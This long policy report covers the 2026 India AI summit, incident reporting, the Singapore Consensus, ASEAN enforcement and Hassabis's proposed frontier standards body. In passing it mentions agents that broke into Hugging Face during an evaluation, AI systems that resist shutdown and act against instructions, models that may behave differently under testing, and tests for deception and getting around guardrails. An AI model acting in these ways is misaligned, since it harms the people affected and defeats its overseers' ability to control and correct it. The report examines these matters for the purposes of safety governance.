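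The fullest record is Digital Watch's machine-generated transcript, which starts partway through Gobind's answer and contains errors such as "good flight" for "good faith" and "sphere" for "spear". The summary published with it is less reliable. For example, it lists as an agreed action that Southeast Asian countries will get their AI safety network running within 12 to 18 months, but that period comes from Donahoe's question, and Gobind's recorded answer contains no date.

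### Incident reporting

Cormann called coordinated transparency and incident reporting the most critical piece of frontier safety infrastructure. He described three stages, only the first of which was well established.

That first stage is the Hiroshima reporting framework. In 2023 the G7 agreed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, and the OECD launched the framework that goes with it at the Paris summit in 2025. Developers answer a standard set of questions about how they manage risk, and the OECD publishes the answers. Cormann said that 25 organisations in nine countries had done this, and that it was now possible for the first time to compare what developers do.

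Asking companies the same questions is useful because readers can compare the answers and see, for example, which company is vaguer about who can delay a release. But the companies are describing themselves, and a careless developer can choose not to take part. The answers also contain much more about what companies plan to do when something goes wrong than about what has gone wrong.

Cormann's second stage would fill that gap by sharing information about failures and near misses. A near miss is an error that could have done harm but did not, such as when an agent tries to email out a customer database and a firewall blocks it. The Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments that works through the OECD, has a common framework for reporting incidents. Its ministers had met at the summit that morning, according to the OECD page *Revisit the OECD.AI Observatory’s activities at the India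 AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026).

A common format matters because the same fault can look different in different places. Suppose a hospital in Osaka reports that its scheduling assistant ignored an order to stop, and a bank in Lyon reports that its fraud checker did the same. If each form records only the product's name, nobody will notice that both products run on the same model. Recording the model and its version as well would show the connection.

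Pooling the reports also helps countries notice rare faults. Suppose a fault occurs once in a million uses, and ten countries each have 300,000 uses a month. Somebody might suspect a pattern after roughly two cases. Any one country has only about a 4% chance of seeing two or more in a given month, but if the ten countries share their reports, the chance is about 80%.

The third stage was more speculative. Cormann thought that the framework could eventually become an international incident response centre, which would coordinate alerts between governments and AI companies. Companies that reported in good faith would not face legal or commercial penalties for doing so.

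American aviation has had a similar bargain since the 1970s. Pilots report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes the names, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it promptly. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents. An AI centre would need limits like these, or a company could escape responsibility for serious harm by being the first to report it. Keeping reports anonymous would also be harder, because there are many thousands of pilots and only a handful of frontier developers. Readers of an alert about an agent with unusual abilities might know at once which company made it.

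Such a centre probably could not have stopped the Hugging Face break-in. The attack began three days after OpenAI's experiment started, so the company had little time to notice the agents' message board, understand it and report it. The stronger case for the centre is that other developers running similar tests could have checked their own systems soon afterwards, without waiting for METR's findings in late August.

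By December 2026 several schemes narrower than the international centre Cormann described were under way. The United States and China had agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents, and Malaysia was planning its own reporting mechanism. Neither government announcement in September promised companies any protection for reporting.

### Testing tools and common standards

Teo began by saying that Singapore often can't set the rules for AI because its people and companies rely on AI from elsewhere. She thought it could still work on turning science into policy, and she explained how using a problem from an earlier job promoting Singapore as an air hub.

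The airport was expanding but had few runways. When a very large aircraft such as an Airbus A380 takes off, it disturbs the air behind it, so the next aircraft has to wait. A minister can't set the length of that wait arbitrarily, because too short a wait endangers the second aircraft and too long a wait wastes a very expensive runway.

In an invented example of the trade-off, a runway with 90 seconds between take-offs handles 40 departures an hour. If every fourth aircraft is an A380 and the one behind it must wait three minutes, the runway handles 32. If tests then show that two minutes is enough, it handles about 37. The airport can then regain five departures an hour without reducing safety, but tests can also show that the three minutes are necessary.

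Teo also said that the gap has to be safe in both a tropical thunderstorm and a snowstorm, which Singapore never has, so tests in one country may not be enough. She added that an airline facing a different rule at every airport will have trouble operating. She wanted countries to develop AI safety standards that are "interoperable", meaning that a company could meet several countries' rules without starting again each time.

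The analogy illustrates the downsides of guessing well, but it is less useful for judging how long an answer remains valid. The air behind an A380 behaves much as it did ten years ago, whether or not someone is measuring it. A safe delay for one AI model might be wrong for its successor six months later.

Teo made two requests for the next 12 months. She wanted a new edition of the Singapore Consensus, an international list of priorities for AI safety research, because parts of the first were out of date almost as soon as it appeared. She also wanted better testing tools, because governments could not keep producing only frameworks and guidelines, and companies did not have a very practical way to show that their systems were safe.

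Singapore kept the first promise quickly. The original consensus came out of a meeting of over 100 people in April 2025, according to Singapore AISI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). Researchers and officials met again on 18 and 19 May 2026, and the new edition followed in July. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 100 contributors from 13 countries.

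The contributors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They also include staff of Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, which is notable after China's near-absence in Delhi. These employees took part as individuals, so nothing in the paper binds their employers. Tallinn, Miailhe and Hodes also contributed.

The first edition grouped research into assessing risks, building safer systems and controlling systems after release. The new edition adds "societal resilience", which means preparing society for the failures and misuse that the other three areas don't prevent. One reason is that, by the report's estimate, models whose weights anyone can download were only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Nobody can recall weights once they are public, so it makes sense to spend more on defences such as patching software faster and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

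Another new priority is AI that resists oversight, which Bengio and colleagues call a major challenge to safety testing in practice. They add that developers increasingly use AI to supervise AI, so human operators may struggle to understand their own oversight system. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing agents, including giving each agent only the permissions it needs and making sure people can interrupt it.

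The report also contains a good argument against relying on research alone. According to the report, existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them. This argument is closer to Gobind's position on the panel than to Teo's.

Progress on testing tools is harder to judge. Singapore's safety institute ran a challenge in 2026 in which people from 14 countries tried to make AI applications leak data, in English and in regional languages. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that they found inconsistent security and inadequate protection in languages other than English. The institute also worked with its South Korean counterpart to test whether agents can do routine office work without leaking data. These are practical exercises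 of the sort Teo had in mind, but data leaks are far less serious than the harms that frontier safety is mainly about.

In a summit session on 17 February, the OECD invited developers everywhere to submit open-source tools to its public catalogue of ways to test and improve AI systems. The British AI Security Institute and the French developer Mistral were among those that co-hosted the session. The catalogue could save a small country from having to build its own tests, if somebody checks which tools work.

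### Enforcement in Southeast Asia

Gobind argued that standards, regulations and even laws are only "strong on paper" without an agency that can enforce them. He wanted each country to build such an agency first, then share its experience with the rest of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). He also wanted experts to study the risks of the next generation of technology before it arrives. When Donahoe asked for a priority for the coming year, Gobind said governments should "institutionalise" the conversation so that it continues after a change of government.

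An agency in Kuala Lumpur can't easily inspect a developer in San Francisco, but it can act against the Malaysian bank or hospital that uses the developer's model. If the agency could fine a bank for deploying a system without evidence of testing, the bank would demand that evidence from the developer, and a large enough group of such customers might get it. This is one way Donahoe's idea about customers' influence could work.

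Malaysia's planned AI Governance Bill would cover both developers and deployers, according to The Star's *AI ecosystem to get new legal framework* (2026). High-risk systems would face stricter safety controls, testing and human oversight, The Star's *Gobind* (2026) reported in October.

The bill is late, however. Donahoe had told the panel's audience that it would reach parliament in 2026. In September, Gobind said it might be delayed until the first quarter of 2027, according to The Star's *AI Governance Bill expected to be tabled in Parliament by Q1 2027* (2026). In October, he expected to present it early in the new year.

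Its purpose seems to have moved closer to frontier safety since the panel. In Delhi, the recorded part of Gobind's answer was about scams, deepfakes and the protection of children and older people. Astro Awani's Malay-language report *RUU Tadbir Urus AI tangani risiko autonomi, penyalahgunaan identiti* says he told parliament on 28 October that the government was aware of AI systems that act against instructions and avoid being switched off, which he said Anthropic had reported. He gave this behaviour, a form of loss of control, as a reason for the law.

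A month later Gobind said that the bill would set up incident reporting to help the government spot patterns and improve safeguards, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026). He wanted it to connect with existing channels, such as the health ministry's for harm to mental health. The government was also developing a Malaysia AI Safety Institute to do research and testing, whereas Gobind's argument in Delhi was mainly about an agency that punishes violations.

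Regional arrangements are weaker still. ASEAN's leaders declared in October 2025 that they would establish an ASEAN AI Safety Network, which Malaysia had pushed for as that year's chair. The network is voluntary (Digital Policy Alert, *ASEAN Member States adopted Declaration on Establishment of ASEAN AI Safety Network*, 2025). It is meant to support ASEAN's existing digital bodies by pooling expertise, guiding policy and working with universities and companies (CADE, *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*). It could help a country with few specialists write a rule or design a test, but it could not make a member enforce one. Donahoe held the network up as a model, but it lacks the enforcement power that Gobind considered essential.

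The network has also been slow to start. Gobind originally said that its headquarters in Kuala Lumpur would open in early 2026 (The Star, *Asean AI Safety Network regional HQ to be established in KL*, 2025). In January the region's digital ministers endorsed the declaration (Bernama, *ASEAN AI Safety Network Secretariat To Be Based In Kuala Lumpur*, 2026). In a speech in Shanghai in July, ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao Kim Hourn, was still promising that the network would be formally established before the end of the year (Kao, *Remarks by H.E. Dr. Kao Kim Hourn, Secretary-General of ASEAN*, 2026).

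In the same speech Kao said there was a consensus that "AI must not surpass or replace humans". Kao probably didn't mean this literally, since most of the speech was about growth and partnership, but a literal reading would rule out what several frontier companies are trying to build.

### Paying for safety at the design stage

Kim answered that everyone is rushing to develop AI systems and safety gets too little investment, so builders should set aside funds for it when they design a system. The World Bank's clients are developing countries, many of which can't predict what new threats they will face. Kim wanted them to learn from companies and governments with more experience, such as technology companies whose "red teams" use AI to attack their own systems before a criminal does.

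He did not say how much to spend or who should pay. The Bank could write the spending into its loans. A government borrowing $20 million for a system that pays welfare benefits might have to reserve $1 million for an outside red team, and the Bank might withhold the last part of the loan until the government had fixed what the team found. The timing matters because some faults are easier to avoid at the start than to remove later. A designer can decide on the first day that the AI may recommend payments but not make them. Imposing that limit after a million people depend on automatic payments would be much harder.

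This would protect a country from a badly built service, and perhaps from a criminal with an AI tool. It would do little about a dangerous frontier model, because the borrower has no say in how the developer trains it.

Kim illustrated the contest between attack and defence with an old East Asian story about a spear that can pierce any shield and a shield that no spear can pierce. He said that AI can find ways into almost any system but can also help build stronger protection, and that nobody knows whether the protection will keep up.

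The second Singapore Consensus reports that new AI models had raised the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000%. Each discovery helps whoever acts on it first. A large American bank might install the repair within days, while an understaffed ministry takes months, so the same discovery could make the bank safer but leave the ministry more exposed to attack. Kim's argument for early funding is strongest here, as long as the money also covers maintenance after launch.

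### Tallinn's slowdown

Tallinn said that, unlike the other panelists, he was less concerned with how people deploy AI than with what happens inside the leading companies. He said these companies were in a "cutthroat race" to build superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than people.

Donahoe asked Tallinn about the statement on superintelligence released in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. Tallinn said the statement had more than 130,000 signatures, many times more than the institute's 2023 open letter, which had asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. The newer demand is much stronger, because the prohibition has no fixed end date and might never be lifted.

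The first condition puts the burden of proof on developers, as many supporters of red lines would. The main difficulty is that nobody has said what would count as a consensus. If 80% of the relevant scientists thought a project was safe and 20% thought it might kill everyone, most people would hesitate to call that a consensus. But if consensus required near-unanimity, a few determined sceptics could block a safe project indefinitely. Gathering evidence is also a problem, because researchers may have to build something close to superintelligence to find out whether they can control it.

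The second condition is about consent more than safety. Supporters can argue that people who would bear the risk should help decide whether to take it. But the statement doesn't specify which public has to agree, and a majority in the United States would not represent anyone in Indonesia.

Donahoe asked what an effective prohibition would look like in practice. Tallinn mostly explained why one might be politically possible. He said the United States hesitates to interfere with AI because it relies on it for its economic and competitive strength. But he said the rest of the world has more people and more economic power, and could act if it understood the danger. He added that a $10 billion project is very hard to carry out and becomes impossible if illegal, so the trillions flowing into AI make it easier to govern.

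This argument is persuasive about companies, which need banks, chip suppliers and power companies that would not knowingly serve an illegal project. It is less persuasive about governments, which can exempt their own projects from the law. It also becomes much weaker if better algorithms reduce the cost from $10 billion to $10 million. A prohibition would therefore need the kind of verification discussed at AISC's briefing on the Tuesday, and it might have to become stricter every year.

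Tallinn's priority for the coming year was to slow down, and he wanted to do this through transparency, so that more people would know what the leaders of AI companies know. He said that Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis had both called for a slowdown in January but could not do it alone. To show how bad relations were, he mentioned a photograph from the day before in which Amodei and Sam Altman, on stage with the Indian prime minister, refused to link hands.

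### Disagreements on the panel

Tallinn and Cormann had different priorities, but Cormann also said that, although slowing down isn't always popular, "occasionally we should actually pause" to test, audit, share information and build confidence that systems work as intended. The summary published with the transcript nonetheless presents Tallinn's slowdown and Cormann's reporting system as rival first steps. When asked at the end for a single priority, Cormann refused to name one and said that governments had to catch up across the board.

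Cormann's pause would last long enough to check a system, while Tallinn's would last until the race itself was under control, so even a company that had passed every test would have to wait to resume work.

Cormann and Tallinn differ more sharply over secrecy, although neither mentioned it. Cormann's response centre depends on companies trusting that they can admit a problem without losing customers or being sued, which will often mean keeping their reports confidential. Tallinn wants the public to be alarmed by what insiders know, which can't happen if the reports stay confidential. The evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment in November, about how fast AI was speeding up the company's own research, is the kind of information Tallinn would want people to see. A centre could partly serve both aims by keeping the initial reports private and publishing the details after a fixed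 delay.

Donahoe and Tallinn disagreed about how much investors matter. Donahoe, an investor herself, said investors play a decisive role in shaping incentives and are largely absent from discussions of governance. Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic, replied that investors no longer matter much. He said the leading companies had outgrown the influence of private backers and would soon sell shares to the public, where another buyer would replace any investor who refused to buy. He thought investors could have made a difference five or ten years earlier.

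He is probably right about any single investor. If a fund with 1% of a company's shares sells them in protest, the price may dip for a day. But a public company has duties that a private one can avoid, such as telling shareholders about serious risks to the business. Those disclosures would be a modest version of the transparency Tallinn asked for, and large funds acting together could press for more.

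Miailhe ended the discussion by saying that the coordination gap was real and urgent but could be closed. He invited everyone to New York, where he hoped to hold the fourth AISC during the UN General Assembly in September. Leaders of more than 20 countries called for binding safety measures in New Delhi that February, adding some of the political pressure that Tallinn wanted. The United States was not among them, which fits Tallinn's account of why a slowdown is difficult.

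## Hassabis's call for urgent research and smart regulation

Demis Hassabis is the chief executive of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures. During the summit week in India, he called for urgent research into the dangers of AI, "smart regulation" and international minimum standards. This was milder than a slowdown, which Jaan Tallinn had told the ministers' panel Hassabis wanted. Hassabis gave few details at the time, but in July he published a plan for an American watchdog that supplied some.

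### What he said in India

Hassabis spoke at the Indian Institute of Science on 17 February, the day before his summit talk. He defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system with all the cognitive abilities that people have. To test for it, he suggested training a system only on material from 1911 or earlier and seeing whether it can come up with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. He thought AI was still a few years from passing this test, according to the transcript, the Indian Institute of Science's *Fireside Chat* (2026).

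On the Wednesday of the summit, Hassabis addressed a packed hall there while AISC held its conference at the Imperial Hotel. He said AGI might arrive in the next five to eight years, according to Metro Vaartha's *AI to revolutionise science, medicine; societal challenges need global cooperation*. That would be between 2031 and 2034. According to Outlook Business' *We Are at a Threshold Moment*, he also said that existing systems stop learning once their developers release them, plan poorly over long periods, and do some tasks much worse than others.

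Hassabis called his outlook "cautious optimism". He believed that researchers would solve the technical problems if they had enough time and brainpower, but that the effects on society might be harder to manage. Even if he is right about human ingenuity, the world could be in trouble if AGI arrives in five years and the safety problems take seven to solve.

Hassabis's main near-term worries were biosecurity and cybersecurity, and he wanted defensive uses of AI to stay ahead of offensive ones. He also pointed out that open-source systems are hard to recall or repair after someone finds a fault.

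In an interview with Bloomberg Television, which Deccan Chronicle's *Google DeepMind CEO Warns of AI Risks, Calls for Global Cooperation* summarised, Hassabis divided the dangers into bad actors who turn useful technology to harmful ends and technical risks that grow as systems become more autonomous. Greater autonomy would make systems more useful, he said, but also more likely to do things their designers had not intended. He doubted that existing institutions were strong enough for what was coming. Because AI crosses borders, he wanted international cooperation, "or maybe at least minimum standards" for how people deploy it.

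The BBC published its interview with Hassabis on Friday 20 February, a few hours before Tallinn's panel. He named the same two threats, misuse and loss of control, and said research on them needed "to be done urgently". According to Malay Mail's *Google's AI boss calls for urgent research into threats* (2026), a news agency report of the interview, he said the industry wanted "smart regulation" for "the real risks". He also admitted that regulators were struggling to keep up with AI.

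The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the duties on developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, more than four years later. At that pace, a law proposed in the week of the Delhi summit would take effect in mid-2030, only months before the period in which Hassabis thought AGI might arrive.

### What he left open

In the published accounts, Hassabis did not say which research was urgent, how much money it needed, or who should provide it. He could have meant finding out whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test, building a stop signal that works on a thousand agents at once, or making it harder to get a model's help with a pathogen. These need different specialists and equipment, and a funder with $100 million would have to choose between them.

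"Smart regulation" is even less specific. It could mean a law that requires every frontier developer to pass an outside test, or one that only requires each developer to publish a policy. Hassabis's phrase "the real risks" suggests that regulators might focus on risks that are not real, but he gave no examples.

Hassabis's request for minimum standards was a little clearer, because he tied it to deployment. Such standards would cover a company that sells a chatbot without checking whether it helps people make weapons. They might not cover the Hugging Face break-in, which began during an evaluation. Standards that address loss of control would have to start in the laboratory.

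He also did not say who would enforce any of this. At the Paris summit a year earlier, he had said that cooperation on AGI "has to be international", but Axios (2025) noted that he had no specific recipe for it. Governments at the summit could therefore agree with his call without having to do anything, although it would be unreasonable to expect draft legislation in a television interview.

### One company's power to slow down

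The BBC asked Hassabis whether he could slow development to give specialists more time. He replied that his company could contribute but was only one of many participants.

The January call for a slowdown that Tallinn attributed to Hassabis and Amodei probably came at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Kinas's (2026) digest of eight interviews from Davos and related events that month includes both men. If Tallinn's account is right, Hassabis was consistent, because he would welcome a slower race but did not think he could slow it by leaving.

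Arithmetic gives this reply some support. Suppose a company is three months ahead of its nearest rival and stops work for six months. After three months, the rival reaches the point where the leader stopped, and then passes it. The six-month pause has delayed the frontier by only three months, and the company has lost its lead. If the company had been in second place, its pause would not have delayed the frontier at all, and might even have made things worse if the companies still racing were less careful.

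But the calculation assumes that everyone else keeps the same pace whatever the company does, and Google's recent history suggests otherwise. Its progress had led OpenAI to declare a "code red", according to Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma* (2026), so OpenAI might ease off a little if Google slowed down. Hassabis seems to feel similar pressure from Google's competitors. A week before the summit, he told the magazine, "If we don't disrupt ourselves, someone else will."

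A company can also offer to slow down conditionally. For example, Google could promise to delay its next model by six months if OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each did the same. Google would lose nothing if they refused, and they would find the offer much harder to ignore than a general wish for more time. The companies would need a way to check that nobody was cheating, which raises the verification problems discussed at Tuesday's briefing.

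Support for acting together grew over the following months. In July, more than 1,200 workers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta asked Washington to help build a plan for a slowdown (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). On 12 September, Amodei called for slower development, and Hassabis, Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported the idea (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Eleven days later, Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). These statements weaken the argument that restraint by one company is pointless because the others would never follow, but they are far from an agreement on who slows down, by how much and for how long.

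### What Google could do without a regulator

Even if a pause by Google alone would change little, its research can still help. A discovery about how to control AI agents is useful whether or not OpenAI makes one too, and Google can publish it for everyone.

Hassabis had said at the Indian Institute of Science that roughly half his team worked on immediate priorities, such as supporting Google's products, and half on the next frontier. He saw it as his job to protect long-range research from commercial pressure. He did not say in that answer how many in either half worked on safety. If a laboratory with 4,000 researchers moved one in twenty of them to safety, it would gain 200 safety researchers, a large number in a field where METR's team inside Anthropic has six members. The laboratory would slow down somewhat but would probably keep its competitive position.

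Google DeepMind was doing some safety work of its own in 2026:

- It had CodeMender, an AI agent that helps developers secure their software. In July Google announced a model for finding and repairing software flaws, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, and at first offered it only to governments and trusted partners, as Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reported.
- Google took part in METR's pilot of outside evaluation in February and March.
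- Google DeepMind employees contributed, as individuals, to the new edition of the Singapore Consensus on safety research.

Hassabis was also considering tools and monitoring systems for frontier laboratories. He told Fast Company Middle East that AI could accelerate chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats within 12 to 18 months.

Much of this work fits the call Hassabis made in Delhi. CodeMender is a good example of AI that strengthens defence, but Google also sells security, so it would have reasons to build such a tool even if Hassabis had never worried about AGI. Research on loss of control is a better test of a company's commitment, because customers are less likely to pay for it directly. Hassabis gave no figure for Google's spending on that research, so it is hard to tell whether he was asking others to join Google's effort or to make up for its shortfall.

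Hassabis's argument is harder to separate from his company's interest in the rules. Google would benefit from rules that slow its rivals, and from light rules that head off heavier ones. Like everyone else, it would also benefit from avoiding a catastrophe. The same proposal could serve all of these purposes, so the best way to judge it is by its details, some of which were available in July.

### The July framework

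On 14 July 2026, Hassabis proposed in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that the United States set up a standards body to test the most advanced AI models. He based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that brokerage firms fund. FINRA polices those firms under the supervision of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

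The United States had no such body in June, when an export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models, Mythos and Fable, overnight. With no established procedure to follow, the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release. OpenAI then agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to government-vetted partners. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call" in an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The agents' attack on Hugging Face probably did not prompt his plan. It began three days before he published, but he had already spent months briefing American and European officials and other laboratory heads.

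In outline, the body would choose a set of benchmarks and a threshold on each. Any model that met the thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", whatever its country of origin and whether or not its weights were public. Smaller models from start-ups and universities would be exempt. Developers would share frontier models with the body before release, and it would test them for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biology, and for attempts to deceive people or get around guardrails. Government laboratories would help with anything that involved national security.

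At first, the developers and the body would set these tests together, and the body would update them perhaps every quarter. Later, the body would write its own tests and keep them secret. Otherwise, a developer could train its model on the questions, and a good score would mean little.

Sharing would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the frontier laboratories.

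| | Delhi, February 2026 | Framework, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Urgent work on misuse and loss of control | Developers should resource safety research sufficiently; no amount given |
| Who pays | Not specified | Mostly industry, for the standards body |
| Rules | "Smart regulation" of "the real risks" | Tests before release, voluntary at first and compulsory later |
| Who enforces them | Not specified | A standards body under federal oversight |
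| International side | Cooperation, or at least minimum standards | The United States starts, and other countries ideally agree on shared standards afterwards |
| Slowing down | Google is one participant among many | The body could coordinate a slowdown |

Hassabis's position changed most on slowing down. In Delhi, he treated the number of competitors as a reason he could do little. In July, he proposed an institution to deal with that problem. The international part of his approach had become less ambitious, at least as a first step, since a single government would begin the work and hope that others joined.

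The research he had called urgent received the least attention. Tests can reveal that a model deceives its operators, but somebody still has to work out how to build one that doesn't. The only passage in the framework that deals with this directly asks developers to give safety and security research "sufficient" resources, along with other good practices such as vetting key staff and publishing technical details of each model. (British parliamentarians had accused Google of failing on that last point when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025.)

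The timing of the tests is also a weakness. Developers would submit a model "up to 30 days" before release, so a developer could comply by submitting it the day before. Kahn described the period as at least 30 days, which would be a much stronger rule. Either version comes too late for dangers that arise during development, which was Apollo Research's objection to testing shortly before release. A company could also use a powerful model internally for months without ever releasing it.

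Hassabis also did not say who would decide that a slowdown was necessary, or what evidence they would need. A board with a majority of independent experts, which he suggested to Axios, would be better placed to decide than the companies. But if the board could only ask for a slowdown, any company that refused would gain on those that complied.

### Reactions to the framework

The industry's response was unusually warm. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis and now runs Microsoft's AI division, endorsed the plan. Altman and Musk both called it thoughtful. David Sacks, a former White House adviser who has generally opposed regulating technology, preferred it to direct government regulation of frontier AI.

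Some of that agreement hid a dispute about authority. Amodei wanted an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that could block model releases from the day it opened. Altman preferred an American-led international forum, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify countries and companies, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). If a model failed a test next month, Amodei's plan would bar the company from releasing it, while Hassabis's would allow the release until the tests became compulsory, and he gave no date for that.

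Yoshua Bengio understood the practical case for starting with voluntary tests, but wanted a precise roadmap to compulsory ones and independent audits of whether companies met the standards. Hassabis's condition that the tests prove effective before they become compulsory is sensible in principle, because a bad compulsory test could block safe models and pass dangerous ones. But somebody has to judge when that condition is met, and a company that dislikes the tests can always find another flaw in them.

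Other critics doubted that FINRA was a good model. Kahn reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring the firms that fund it over the investors it should protect. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label risky firms "restricted", it labelled none. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises securities litigation firms, thought at least 13 deserved the label. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, said its fines were so low that some large brokerages found it cheaper to pay them than to comply.

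The last problem might be less severe for AI if the tests became compulsory. A company expecting to earn $500 million in a new model's first month would happily pay a $20 million fine to skip a 30-day review. It would care much more about losing access to the American market. The body would still have a conflict of interest, because it would depend on money from the companies it might have to shut out. An independent majority on the board would help if the companies did not choose those members.

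Carmi Levy, an independent technology analyst, called the proposal a "self-serving roadmap" for an industry that was racing ahead regardless of the harm. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, later accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He was complaining about who writes the rules and whose interests they protect. Cohere competes with those laboratories, so it also has an interest in the rules.

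The charge is strongest where rules impose fixed costs. A certification process that needs 50 lawyers and security engineers is a minor expense for Google but a serious one for a start-up. But the framework exempts developers below the frontier, and a company that can afford to train a frontier model can probably afford to have it tested. Open-source developers, whom Hassabis offered seats on the board, have more reason to worry. If a test finds a fault after release, Google can repair its own model, but open-source developers can't repair every downloaded copy, so a cautious board might hold their models to a stricter standard.

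The framework would also do little about a model that its makers never meant to sell. Once the tests were compulsory, foreign companies would have to pass them to sell to American customers, and other countries might come to rely on the results, as many do with American decisions about medicines. But Kahn pointed out that a government could build a powerful model for its own military without caring about access to the American market. To address military models like that, Hassabis would still need the international agreement he had asked for in Delhi.

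### What had come of it by December 2026

Within a week, the Trump administration had taken up the idea and was considering an independent regulator to vet models with input from industry, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Kahn added that the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had helped develop the proposal and that the SEC would oversee the new body.

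The government's part of the plan then stalled. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it, and a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, by 李 on a Chinese financial news site, reports that the White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further. This was consistent with the US position in Delhi, where the head of its delegation had rejected global governance of AI.

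The three companies went ahead without the government. On 15 September OpenAI said that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, and traced the idea to Hassabis. Nine days later The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch the body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The plan has changed a good deal since July, but the timetable has slipped only slightly from the one Hassabis gave Axios that month, when he said he wanted a body operating before the end of the year.

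The new authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, accredit outside auditors, and work out how companies should carry out their existing safety promises. The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself, as Hassabis had proposed, or how it would divide that work with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It was also unclear who would belong. The planners did not expect to include Meta or many open-source developers in the first round of assessments, although their models could come under the standards later if they became capable enough.

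Possible leaders included Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's former science adviser. Beth Barnes, who heads METR, was on a list of possible scientific advisers. The working group had not yet approached everyone on its lists.

Without the government, the authority can't keep a model that fails its tests off the American market, and that was the strongest power in Hassabis's framework. Coordinating a slowdown, which is not among the authority's reported functions, would also be difficult because rival companies that agree to hold back their products risk breaking competition law. Federal oversight would probably have given them some protection. As of early December 2026, the three companies do not appear to have launched the authority.

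## Frontier risk in the official sessions and speeches

Hassabis was one of several people who talked about severe risks on the summit's own stage. A week before the opening, Abhishek Singh, a lead organiser and head of the government's IndiaAI Mission, had said that the safety and security of frontier models would "remain on the table", according to Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much*.

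The promise was limited. In the same interview, Abhishek Singh said that the conversation had moved on from Bletchley Park and that over the previous two years "the worst has not come true". His three main goals were to use AI to help people and promote innovation, to present India as a supplier of AI services to the world, and to widen access to computing, data and algorithms.

Two years without a catastrophe is weak evidence of safety. Even if the chance of a catastrophe were 5% a year, the chance of avoiding one for two years would be about 90%. The systems had also changed. As Transformer pointed out, Anthropic and OpenAI had just warned that they could no longer rule out serious risks from their latest models.

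### The working group on safe and trusted AI

Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the data science and AI department at the engineering university IIT Madras, chaired the summit's working group on safe and trusted AI, with co-chairs from Brazil and Japan. He told Nidhi Singh of the think tank Carnegie India, in their *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (2026), that the group's only members were governments and international organisations.

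The group held an official meeting in Chennai in December 2025. CeRAI's *Conclave on Safe and Trusted AI* (2025) lists two main topics on the agenda: a shared repository of safety tools and datasets, and ways for developing countries to put AI governance principles into practice. The provisional list of panelists included people from the Frontier Model Forum and Britain's AI Security Institute, so frontier experts were at least invited. Neither topic was specifically about misuse or loss of control, although a repository could hold tests for both.

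The repository became the Trusted AI Commons. The other planned output became less ambitious. Before the summit, Abhishek Singh called it a "global governance framework for AI". Ravindran later described the result as a high-level guidance note and said it was not a framework. The note lists issues that a national AI policy should address, and 22 countries endorsed it. Ravindran thought almost none of them would have endorsed it if it had told them what to do.

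He also said that he and his co-chairs never disagreed on substance. They shared the view that regulation should not stifle AI adoption. This made agreement easier and probably kept the more demanding questions about frontier models off the list.

### A count of the sessions

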